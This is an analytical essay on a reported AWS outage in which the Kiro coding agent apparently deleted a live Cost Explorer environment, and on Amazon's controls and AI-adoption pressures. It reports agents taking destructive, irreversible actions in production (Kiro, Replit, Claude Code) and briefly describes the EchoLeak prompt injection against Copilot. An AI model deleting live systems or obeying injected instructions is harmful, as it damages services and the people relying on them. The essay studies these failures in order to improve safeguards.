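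Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, argues in *Why I don’t like “Correction of Error”* (2025) that live systems keep running despite being full of undetected defects, so a defect can't by itself explain an outage. The same is true of excess permissions, which do no harm until someone or something uses them. Amazon hasn't said how long the role had its excess permissions. If it had them for months, a full explanation also has to cover what was different that day.

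*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a way to investigate such cases. It traces an incident through system factors (such as how a developer trained the agent), contextual factors (such as the tools and access it had) and "cognitive errors" (such as a poor choice between possible actions). The term "cognitive errors" describes the agent's behaviour and doesn't assume that it thinks like a person. Under this approach, excess access and a bad decision can both contribute to the same incident, so an investigator who finds excess access still has reason to look for a bad decision.

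### Whether it could have happened by hand

Amazon's second premise is true, since engineers were deleting production systems by accident long before AI agents existed. An unconfirmed account would make it stronger. LowEndBox's *The New Reality*, a blog post about an editorial in The Register, relays this account, which was pieced together from Reddit posts, other comments and Amazon's statement. In it, Kiro triggered a routine CloudFormation replacement while the user was in a production environment by mistake. The same edit made by hand could have triggered the same replacement.

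But showing that a failure was possible without AI doesn't show that it was equally likely. Suppose engineers working by hand would delete a live environment in one of 1,000 repairs, and an agent given the same 1,000 repairs would do so in ten. At most one of the agent's ten deletions would also have happened by hand, so the agent made the difference in at least nine. In general, that minimum share is

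(a − h) / a

where a is the agent's rate of such deletions, h is the rate for engineers working by hand, and a is the larger of the two. Here it is (10 − 1) / 10, or 90%. Amazon's premise is true whenever h is above zero, even if a is a hundred times larger.

There are reasons to expect the rates to differ, though they don't show by how much. Brent Ellis, an analyst at Forrester, told Tech Brew (2026) that an AI "will use whatever resources it has access to" to reach its goal, whereas people know what they should and shouldn't do. But an agent doesn't get tired, and it can read far more of the logs before acting than a person can.

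### The missing figures on mistakes

Only Amazon's third premise could supply that number, but the company published no data with it. The premise's wording also varies between reports. The FT paraphrased Amazon as saying it had not seen evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. In The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, a spokesperson said the company had seen no "compelling evidence", which could still be true if Amazon had seen evidence it found unconvincing.

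To support the claim, Amazon would need to publish how many production changes engineers made with and without agents, how many of each caused an incident, and how severe those incidents were. It would also have to compare similar tasks, because agents will look safer than they are if engineers give them mostly easy jobs, and less safe than they are if engineers use them mainly when something is already broken.

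Layoffs complicate any comparison of incident rates over time. Engineers at Amazon told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more "Sev2s", incidents that need a rapid response to avoid an outage. A rise in incidents since Amazon introduced agents could therefore come from having fewer staff, so the run of outages that critics point to does not by itself prove that AI is at fault.

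Serious outages are also rare, so a real difference in risk is hard to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that changes made by hand cause one outage per 10,000 and changes made by agents cause two. After 5,000 changes by agents, Amazon would expect one outage, compared with 0.5 if agents were as safe as people. If outages occur independently, the chance of seeing none is about e^(−1), or 37%, with the riskier agents and e^(−0.5), or 61%, with the safer ones. A company could easily have agents that are twice as risky as people and truthfully report no evidence of it. Near misses, such as deletions that AWS refused or an engineer rejected, would give Amazon more events to count.

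Little internal evidence has leaked, and it counts only weakly against Amazon. The retail briefing note from March listed generative AI among the contributing factors but, as far as anyone has reported, gave no rates.

Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told Tech Brew that "the bar for AI code is the human error rate". That is a fair standard for deciding whether to use the tools. He added that errors could spread more widely if the big cloud companies all use the same AI coding platform, so AI code might still be riskier than human code at the same error rate.

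Even perfect figures on error rates wouldn't establish that the agent's involvement in December was a coincidence, because an agent that is no more error-prone than engineers overall could still have caused this outage. Only the facts of the case can show whether it did.

### Two substitutions

One way to look for the cause is to imagine changing one part of the incident at a time and ask whether Cost Explorer would still have failed.

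One test is whether an engineer working by hand, with the same fault to repair and the same overly broad role, would also have deleted the environment. An engineer who knew the environment was live would probably have looked for a smaller repair, in which case Kiro's choice to delete it mattered. But an engineer who thought the role couldn't touch production, or who didn't realise they were working in production, might have deleted it too.

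If Kiro had been using a correct role that didn't allow deletion, AWS would have refused the request and the environment would have survived, which would make the role a cause. However, nobody has published what the role was supposed to allow. The people who maintain Cost Explorer may sometimes need to rebuild it, so a correct role could have included deletion. Even without permission to delete, Kiro might have taken the service down with an update that the role did allow.

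Together, the two substitutions have four possible results:

| | Engineer by hand also causes the outage | Engineer by hand doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Kiro with a corrected role doesn't cause it** | The role mattered and the agent didn't, as Amazon argues | The outage needed both the role and the agent |
| **Kiro with a corrected role still causes it** | Neither made the difference, so the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in the task or the environment | The agent mattered and the role didn't |

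The outage probably required both user error and AI error. Amazon says the permissions were too broad, and an engineer who knew the service was live would not usually start by deleting it. But this is a guess, because nobody has publicly interviewed the engineer or described the fault.

Amazon's unpublished postmortem may contain much of the missing information, including the role's intended permissions. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep an agent's full activity logs, its written reasoning and details of how it got access to its tools. They also want investigators to be able to re-run an incident with the same version of the model. For the Kiro case, Amazon could build a copy of the broken environment, give Kiro the original request 100 times and count how often it deletes the environment. Amazon couldn't run the same test on the engineer, who now knows the outcome.

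Without such records, investigators can list possible causes but can't choose between them. Ezell and colleagues had this problem with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract confidential data. From the public advisories, they couldn't tell whether Copilot had failed to recognise the hidden instructions as malicious or had recognised them and obeyed anyway. A postmortem might also leave some doubt, because an agent's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its actions. Incident analysis in AI safety is also still "nascent", according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

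### The case for blaming the access

Amazon's position is more persuasive without the word "coincidence". Limiting a role's permissions protects against a coding agent, a faulty script, a tired engineer and an intruder with stolen credentials, while a change to Kiro would protect only against Kiro. If Amazon had blamed its AI and promised a better model, it might have left the same role in place, and someone could later have misused it by hand.

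Access is also easier to check than an agent's behavior. Engineers can read a policy to see whether it permits deletion, but testing can't prove that an agent will never propose it. And an engineer who expects the AI to be blamed may supervise it less carefully.

This is a good argument for fixing the role's permissions first, but it doesn't show that the agent played no part. Amazon could have fixed the permissions and said it was also investigating why Kiro deleted a live environment. Access limits also can't help when the agent needs the dangerous permission to do its job.

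### The case against blaming the user

The critics start from the reported decision to delete and recreate the environment. If the FT's sources are right, Kiro made that decision, not the engineer. The engineer let Kiro work, possibly approved a request, and was wrong about a set of permissions that even specialists find hard to work out. A system that is safe only while everyone knows their exact privileges will eventually fail, because some people won't know them.

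*What really caused that AWS outage in December?* compares the engineer to a passenger in a self-driving car that suddenly goes straight on at a bend. The passenger is officially in charge but has no time to take over. The comparison is imperfect because Kiro, unlike a car at 65 miles an hour, can pause for approval. It fits better if the engineer had turned off the approval prompts, or if the prompt didn't make the deletion clear.

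Critics also distrust Amazon's motives. The company sells these tools to AWS customers, which, as GeekWire noted, makes any story about outages caused by AI "particularly unwelcome". Quinn couldn't recall AWS publicly demanding that the FT correct its coverage of a routine disruption before AI was involved. He doesn't consider AI coding tools "uniquely dangerous", but he complains that Amazon puts more effort into defending the AI's reputation than that of its engineers. Amazon's commercial motive is a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't make the company's explanation false.

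Some critics claim more than the evidence supports. No source has reported that Kiro set up the faulty role, although the flyingpenguin post describes the agent as "autonomously misconfiguring production infrastructure". Kiro's decision to delete the environment also doesn't prove that it reasoned badly, because it may have had no information marking the environment as live. In that case, the remedy would be to give the agent better information.

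### What accident researchers make of "human error"

Investigators of plane crashes and hospital accidents have argued about this kind of explanation for decades. The psychologist James Reason distinguished a "person approach", which blames whoever was closest to the accident, from a "system approach", which looks at the conditions they worked in. *It is time to talk about people* quotes his premise that "humans are fallible and errors are to be expected", even in the best organisations.

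In Reason's model, an organisation's defences are like slices of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when the holes line up. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* explains that some holes are active failures, which are mistakes by the people doing the work, and others are latent failures, such as poor management decisions or flawed design. In the December case, the engineer's misjudgement would be an active failure. The excess permissions and the reported lack of a second approver would be latent failures because they existed before the repair began.

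Safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* that finding human error is "only the beginning of your journey, not a convenient conclusion". In an earlier book, excerpted by CPS Reading Room (2024), he called it a persistent myth that a mishap has one true cause.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed an accident analysis method called CAST. MIT OpenCourseWare's course slides, *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, warn against "root cause seduction", in which naming one cause gives people a feeling of control, so they fix the symptom and the same accident happens again. Slides published by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, add that operators are almost always in the sequence of events, so an investigator can always pick something they did as the cause.

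This research counts against "user error" as a final answer, but "AI error" is no better, because blaming Kiro's choice also focuses only on the last person or system to act. It doesn't explain why the agent had the permissions, what information it had, or why nobody else saw the plan.

AWS gives its own customers similar advice. Its guide to the Correction of Error process recommends the "five whys", in which a team keeps asking why each cause occurred. When the answer is human error, the guide says, the team should ask why the error was possible. In December, Cost Explorer failed because Kiro reportedly deleted the service's environment. A team using this method would ask why AWS allowed the deletion, which leads to the role, and also why Kiro treated deletion as a repair. Amazon's public account addresses only the first question.

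### How the diagnosis changes the safeguards

A company that blames the user's access will choose some different controls from one that blames the agent's decision:

| Control | If the user's access was at fault | If the agent's choice was at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Remove excess permissions from the role | Yes | Yes |
| Second person's approval before a deletion | Yes | Yes |
| Deletion locks and tested rollback | Yes | Yes |
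| Training on roles, and tools that show what a role allows | Yes | Helps only if engineers then supervise the agent more closely |
| Second person's approval of access | Yes | Weak, because the agent chooses its actions later |
| Separate, narrower role for the agent | Optional | Yes |
| Clear labels that tell the agent an environment is live | Optional | Yes |
| Tests of how often the agent proposes destructive repairs | No | Yes |

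The controls in the first three rows make sense under either diagnosis, because they limit or check the deletion whether a person or an AI agent requests it. Amazon could adopt all three without deciding whether the user or the AI was to blame.

The two safeguards Amazon has named, training and mandatory peer review, fit its own diagnosis better. Training addresses the engineer's misunderstanding, but it has a poor reputation as a sole remedy. *Beyond “root cause”* (Furniss and Avery, 2026) describes the familiar report that gives human error as the cause and retraining as the fix, followed a few months later by a very similar incident. Amazon also requires peer review, but as worded, that rule covers access to production and not what an agent does there.

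Hochstein warns that constraints added after an incident can push people into dangerous workarounds, and he recommends studying how the work normally gets done before changing it. Engineers may have successfully let Kiro finish repairs many times before December. If so, they had good reason to trust it, and a rule written as if the December engineer's decision were an isolated lapse may not change the habit.

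The diagnosis matters most to AWS's customers. If the role's permissions alone caused the outage, Amazon can fix the problem in its own accounts, and other Kiro users don't have to do anything. If Kiro is prone to using deletion as a routine repair, every customer who runs it with broad permissions has the same problem, and peer review and training inside Amazon won't protect them.

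## What the missing controls show about Amazon's internal use of agents

The FT's sources said that in both incidents, engineers could let an agent make changes without a colleague's approval. This claim concerns Amazon as a whole, not just one engineer. Amazon may have given agents access to production with little thought, or it may have had a sensible rule that didn't cover every case.

### What "no peer review" could mean

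Suppose an engineer repairs a live billing report without a colleague's approval. The company may have had no rule requiring approval for such repairs. It may have had a rule but trusted people to follow it. Or its software may have enforced the rule for most engineers but exempted this engineer's role, by design or by mistake.

| | Position of the engineer who acts alone | What the company has to fix |
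|---|---|---|
| No rule | Has done nothing wrong | Write a rule and enforce it |
| A rule that nothing enforces | Has broken the rule, and no software objected | Make the software refuse unapproved work |
| An enforced rule that the role escapes | Has got past a check that would stop most colleagues | Find the exemptions and close them |

In the December incident, AWS probably had an enforced review rule that did not apply to the engineer's role. Techzine, citing the FT, reports that the engineers "did not require approval from a second person", although such approval was normally required. Clare Liguori wrote in 2020 that AWS's pipelines already blocked changes that nobody had reviewed. Amazon's own explanation also fits, because a role with unexpectedly broad permissions could have let the engineer bypass the pipeline.

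Amazon argued that the user was at fault, so it would have had a reason to mention any written rule the engineer had broken. It mentioned none and blamed the access settings. But companies often avoid accusing an employee in public, so this omission is only weak evidence that no unenforced rule existed.

The word "mandatory" in Amazon's announcement complicates this, because it suggests that review wasn't already required. AWS may have enforced review in its pipelines but had no general rule for engineers who entered production directly. In that case, the engineer avoided review by entering production directly. If the FT's sources are right, though, AWS did have a two-person norm.

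Much less is known about the Amazon Q Developer incident. The FT's sources said the same thing about approval, but Amazon says the event happened outside AWS, where AWS's norms may never have applied. If so, it is more plausible that no rule existed than it is for the December incident. Nobody has described the role, the system or the usual procedure, so the evidence doesn't favour any of the three possibilities.

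Amazon's clearest case of an unenforced rule came later, with no reported link to an agent. According to the documents Business Insider obtained, one operator changed the online shop on 5 March 2026 without going through Modeled Change Management, and nothing stopped the change.

### The instruction to favour Kiro

About three weeks before the December incident, Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) described a memo to Amazon's engineers, posted on the company's internal news site, that made Kiro "our recommended AI-native development tool for Amazon". Two senior vice-presidents signed it, Peter DeSantis of AWS and Dave Treadwell, who later led the retail arm's response to the March outages. An Amazon spokesperson confirmed that the memo was real.

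The memo didn't ban outside tools. Amazon promised to keep supporting the ones its engineers already used but said it didn't plan to add others. Reuters also reported that Amazon had marked OpenAI's coding agent Codex "Do Not Use" in October, after assessing it for about six months. Amazon briefly gave Claude Code the same label, then reversed the decision after a reporter asked about it.

Business Insider reported on the resulting discontent in February 2026. TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions*, which summarizes that report, says engineers needed formal approval to use outside AI coding tools for production code or live products. Another summary, Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code* (2026), says about 1,500 employees backed official adoption of Claude Code on an internal forum. Some pointed out that Amazon expected them to sell the tool to AWS customers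 but didn't let them use it themselves. Amazon replied that it had no explicit ban, only stricter requirements for production.

Amazon relented in May. Tangermann, citing Business Insider, reports in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool* that a vice-president told staff Claude Code was becoming available and Codex would follow a week later. Amazon said its teams still primarily used Kiro.

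The 1,500 employees wanted a rival agent, so their request isn't evidence of widespread worry about safety. The FT did find some employees who were worried about it. Techzine reports that some doubted AI tools were useful for most of their work because of the risk of errors.

The approval process for outside tools also shows that Amazon was restricting coding agents in production before its FT rebuttal. But that process controlled which company's agent an engineer could use. It did not limit what an approved agent could do, and Kiro was the agent Amazon recommended.

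### Targets and tracking

The FT's February report said Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was closely monitoring adoption. TechRadar adds that the target could rise as more people took up the tools. The target is easy to meet, because asking an AI tool one question a week counts towards it, as does letting an agent repair a live system.

Amazon tracks employees' AI use through an internal system called Clarity, according to two people who spoke to The Information. Clarity also records office attendance. The Asia Business Daily's *How Much Are You Using Our AI?*, which retells The Information's reporting, says Amazon factors AI use into employee evaluations.

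Amazon disputes that usage figures measure performance. In a statement to PYMNTS for *Amazon Workers Say Pressure Leads to Needless AI Use*, the company said it had no central mandate for teams to use AI tools. It said it tracks tokens, the units of text that AI models process, to understand cost and efficiency.

Employees, however, described pressure to use AI. The Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*, published in May 2026, quotes one employee as saying of the token figures, "Managers are looking at it". Mediaweek, summarising a report by 404 Media, mentions an employee who inflated their usage after being told in a performance review that they weren't using AI enough. Individual managers can apply pressure even if Amazon has no central mandate.

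Some employees gave agents pointless work to climb a leaderboard called KiroRank, until Amazon shut it down. Treadwell told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. Amazon told 404 Media that a group of employees had built the leaderboard to raise awareness.

Pointless tasks waste money but don't necessarily affect production. Weekly deployments per engineer, a measure used in Amazon's retail division, is more relevant to outages. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (2026) summarises an internal document, obtained by Business Insider, that tracks this measure. Each deployment puts a change into production, so a team that deploys more often has more chances to break something. The division wanted 80% of its engineering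 teams to work in "AI-native" ways, and about 60% did by February. It expected at least 25 teams to increase their output tenfold this year.

According to People Matters, the document cites Goodhart's Law, the principle that people distort a measure once it becomes a target. To guard against this, the division also surveys employees on how they feel about the tools.

### Did Amazon push adoption faster than it built controls?

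Critics can point to a plausible sequence in which Amazon recommended Kiro to its engineers in November, an engineer using Kiro interrupted a service in December, and Amazon then added safeguards. A senior AWS employee called the outages "entirely foreseeable". The retail briefing note from March listed AI uses whose safeguards were "not yet fully established", which suggests that at least one person inside Amazon saw the same gap in the retail business.

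Most of the documented pressure, however, came later or has no clear starting date:

| Form of promotion | In place before the December incident? |
|---|---|
| Memo recommending Kiro | Yes, Reuters reported it on 25 November 2025 |
| Target for 80% of developers to use AI weekly | Unclear, the FT reported it in February 2026 |
| Leaderboards for token use | No, the FT says tracking on them began in 2026 |
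| Retail target for 80% of teams | Unclear, the earliest published figure is from February 2026 |

The leaderboards can't explain what an engineer did the previous month, but the memo could. It recommended a tool, though as far as Reuters reported, it contained no instruction to skip a review or give Kiro more access. Nobody has reported why the engineer chose Kiro for the repair. They may have been following the memo or using a tool they already liked.

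The memo also can't account for the other incident, which reportedly involved Amazon Q Developer.

Evidence from 2026 strengthens this reading. In the spring, months after announcing its safeguards, Amazon began widely deploying MeshClaw, an internal tool that lets employees create agents to act on their behalf. The Financial Times reported that it could start code deployments as well as sort email. Several employees worried about giving it permission to act for them, and one said, "The default security posture terrifies me." A deployment started this way may still have to wait for a reviewer before it completes. But the employees' concern was the same one the December incident had raised, that an agent with a person's access might do something the person never intended.

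Amazon told the newspaper that it was committed to "safe, secure and responsible" AI and that thousands of employees used MeshClaw for repetitive tasks. It didn't describe the tool's limits.

### Did agents fall under rules written for people?

Amazon may never have deliberately decided to let agents act without restrictions. It may have applied its existing rules for what engineers could do in production, since engineers ran the agents as tools. A broad role that was tolerable when an engineer typed each command became more dangerous when an agent chose the commands, but perhaps nothing prompted anyone to review it.

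The FT's sources said an agent gets the same permissions as its engineer, which fits this reading. Amazon's defence, in which the company treats the agent's access as the user's, also fits, as does a peer review rule with no special provision for agents.

This reading can explain both incidents, even though they involved different tools and possibly different parts of the company. It holds even if nobody at Amazon was reckless or under pressure.

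In December, the changes reportedly didn't require a second person's approval, and the role reportedly had the wrong permissions. Both would have been failures even if the engineer had been working by hand, so Amazon can't have been merely applying a sound set of human rules to a new kind of tool.

At least one team, Kiro operations, revisited its rules. It gives its triage agent read-only access to AWS, although nobody has said whether it already did so before December.

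### Was it an ordinary access mistake?

According to Amazon, an engineer had the wrong permissions, a minor service went down, and the company fixed the problem. Companies with thousands of engineers often make access mistakes, and outsiders can learn little about company policy from most of them. Amazon has confirmed the faulty access, but the claims that approvals were missing and that agents were treated as extensions of their users come from anonymous employees.

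Two incidents are also too few to establish a pattern unless we know how often agents worked in production without trouble. If Amazon's engineers let agents change live systems 1,000 times in those months, two failures would be an alarming rate of one in 500. If they did so 100,000 times, the rate would be one in 50,000, and engineers working by hand might do no better. Amazon hasn't published the total. There may also have been more than two incidents, since the senior employee said "at least two".

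The FT's sources may not be typical of Amazon's engineers. People who talk to reporters about a tool often have a complaint about it, and the newspaper found them while investigating failures. They may still be right about the approval process, because four people described the December incident, and Amazon disputed several other points in its public rebuttal but didn't deny that the engineer lacked a second approver.

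Amazon's response is the main reason to doubt that this was an isolated mistake. Fixing one bad role would only have required changing that role, but Amazon announced "numerous safeguards", including a review requirement that appears to apply to everyone who accesses production. Amazon said it likes to learn from small events before they become large ones. That is a good reason to act, but a company-wide rule makes sense only if other engineers could have made the same mistake.

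The evidence best supports the view that Amazon applied its rules for people to agents without revisiting them, and that those rules already had gaps. An access mistake did happen, but it alone doesn't explain why the engineer needed no approval, or why the FT's sources reported the same gap in another incident. The charge that Amazon put adoption ahead of safety is better supported for 2026 than for December 2025. A leaked postmortem could easily change this judgement, for example by showing that the engineer had permission to skip review to meet an adoption target.

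### Whether Amazon was unusual

Other users of coding agents have had accidents too. TechTarget mentions that an agent from the software company Replit "went awry" for an early adopter in July 2025. When Claude Code erased Alexey Grigorev's course website in 2026, the agent could reach the live database and nobody checked the deletion first. No colleague had to approve Grigorev's changes, whereas AWS had for years normally required a second person's approval. Grigorev later told Nolan that he hoped others would learn from his mistakes and add safeguards to their own work.

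Amazon wasn't unusual in giving an agent access to something it could destroy. But it should be held to a higher standard than one engineer running a website, because it has the staff to check an agent's work before it affects customers.

Near misses suggest that the problem is wider than the published accidents. David Loker, a vice-president at the code review company CodeRabbit, told Nolan about AI-written code there that would have taken down the live database. The code looked valid and might have passed a quick review, but it rested on wrong assumptions about the company's systems. James Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told TechTarget that some of his clients, not AWS specifically, complain of "lazy engineering", in which developers under pressure to deliver give the AI too much freedom. Both men sell advice or products to companies with this problem, but neither had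 an obvious reason to defend Amazon.

Amazon was not alone in rewarding heavy use. *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a leaderboard at Meta that ranked about 85,000 workers by the tokens they consumed, and reports of similar behaviour at Microsoft. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg, "You get the behavior that you create the incentive for", but added that most people won't try a new way of working without some incentive. All three companies have invested heavily in AI, so they have commercial reasons to want their own staff to use it enthusiastically.

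### How Amazon uses agents in late 2026

By the middle of 2026, agents were writing most of the code at Amazon. AWS chief executive Matt Garman told Platformer around June, in *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*, that most of the company's developers no longer write code by hand, though people still do most of the work on some types of code. He said AI-native teams spend more of their time "babysitting deployments, because the deployment systems haven't necessarily caught up."

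Garman presented this as a bottleneck that Amazon was working to remove. Removing it could improve safety if Amazon replaces the babysitting with staged releases and automatic rollback. If Amazon mainly removes pauses, agents will put mistakes into production faster. Three months earlier, Treadwell had been adding "controlled friction" to the most critical parts of the shop.

Liguori's (2026) conference talk, *From AI-Assisted to AI-Native*, gives the most detail on how these teams work. Engineers write perhaps 1–2% of their code themselves. They aim to give several agents enough direction to run in parallel for hours without interruption. In one project, six engineers took 76 days to build a system that Amazon had expected to need 30 people for 18 months, though the six included some of its leading experts.

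Amazon's retail arm also followed 50 more ordinary teams for most of a year. Half of them increased how often they put changes into production by less than three times. The other half had a median increase of 4.5 times, close to the fivefold rise in the earlier invented example of overloaded reviewers. Liguori attributes the difference to how thoroughly the teams reorganised their work, though no one could prove this from the pilot. Amazon wanted to extend the approach to another 2,000 teams in 2026.

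The talk suggests that Amazon prepared for agents rather than simply ordering everyone to use them. Almost every team that Amazon interviewed became less productive at first, because it had to prepare its code and tests before agents could work alone. Liguori warned against an immediate company-wide mandate for that reason. But the preparation was mainly meant to help agents produce working code. Agents test their changes on an engineer's laptop against simulated versions of other services, and keep correcting the code until the tests pass. That catches faulty code, but it wouldn't stop an agent with production credentials from deleting a live environment.

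Liguori says review remains difficult, particularly for early-career engineers, who may find it harder to judge an agent's code than to write their own. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan in March that people now rely on AI so heavily that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". This is one engineer's impression, and AWS's pipelines should still require an approval, but it suggests that some approvals may involve little reading of the code.

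Liguori also recommends making decisions faster once agents have shortened the time spent coding, especially decisions that are easy to reverse. Deleting an environment with no replacement ready would not meet that condition. The talk doesn't cover who must approve access to production or what an agent may do there.

AWS has meanwhile released more products for agents that work alone. It launched Kiro Crew in August, and at its re:Invent conference in December it announced controls such as separate identities for agents and Greenlight, a service that enforces a company's rules. Several of these controls would address the weaknesses that the December 2025 incident exposed. Customers can buy or try the new products, but AWS hasn't said whether its own engineers have to use the controls.
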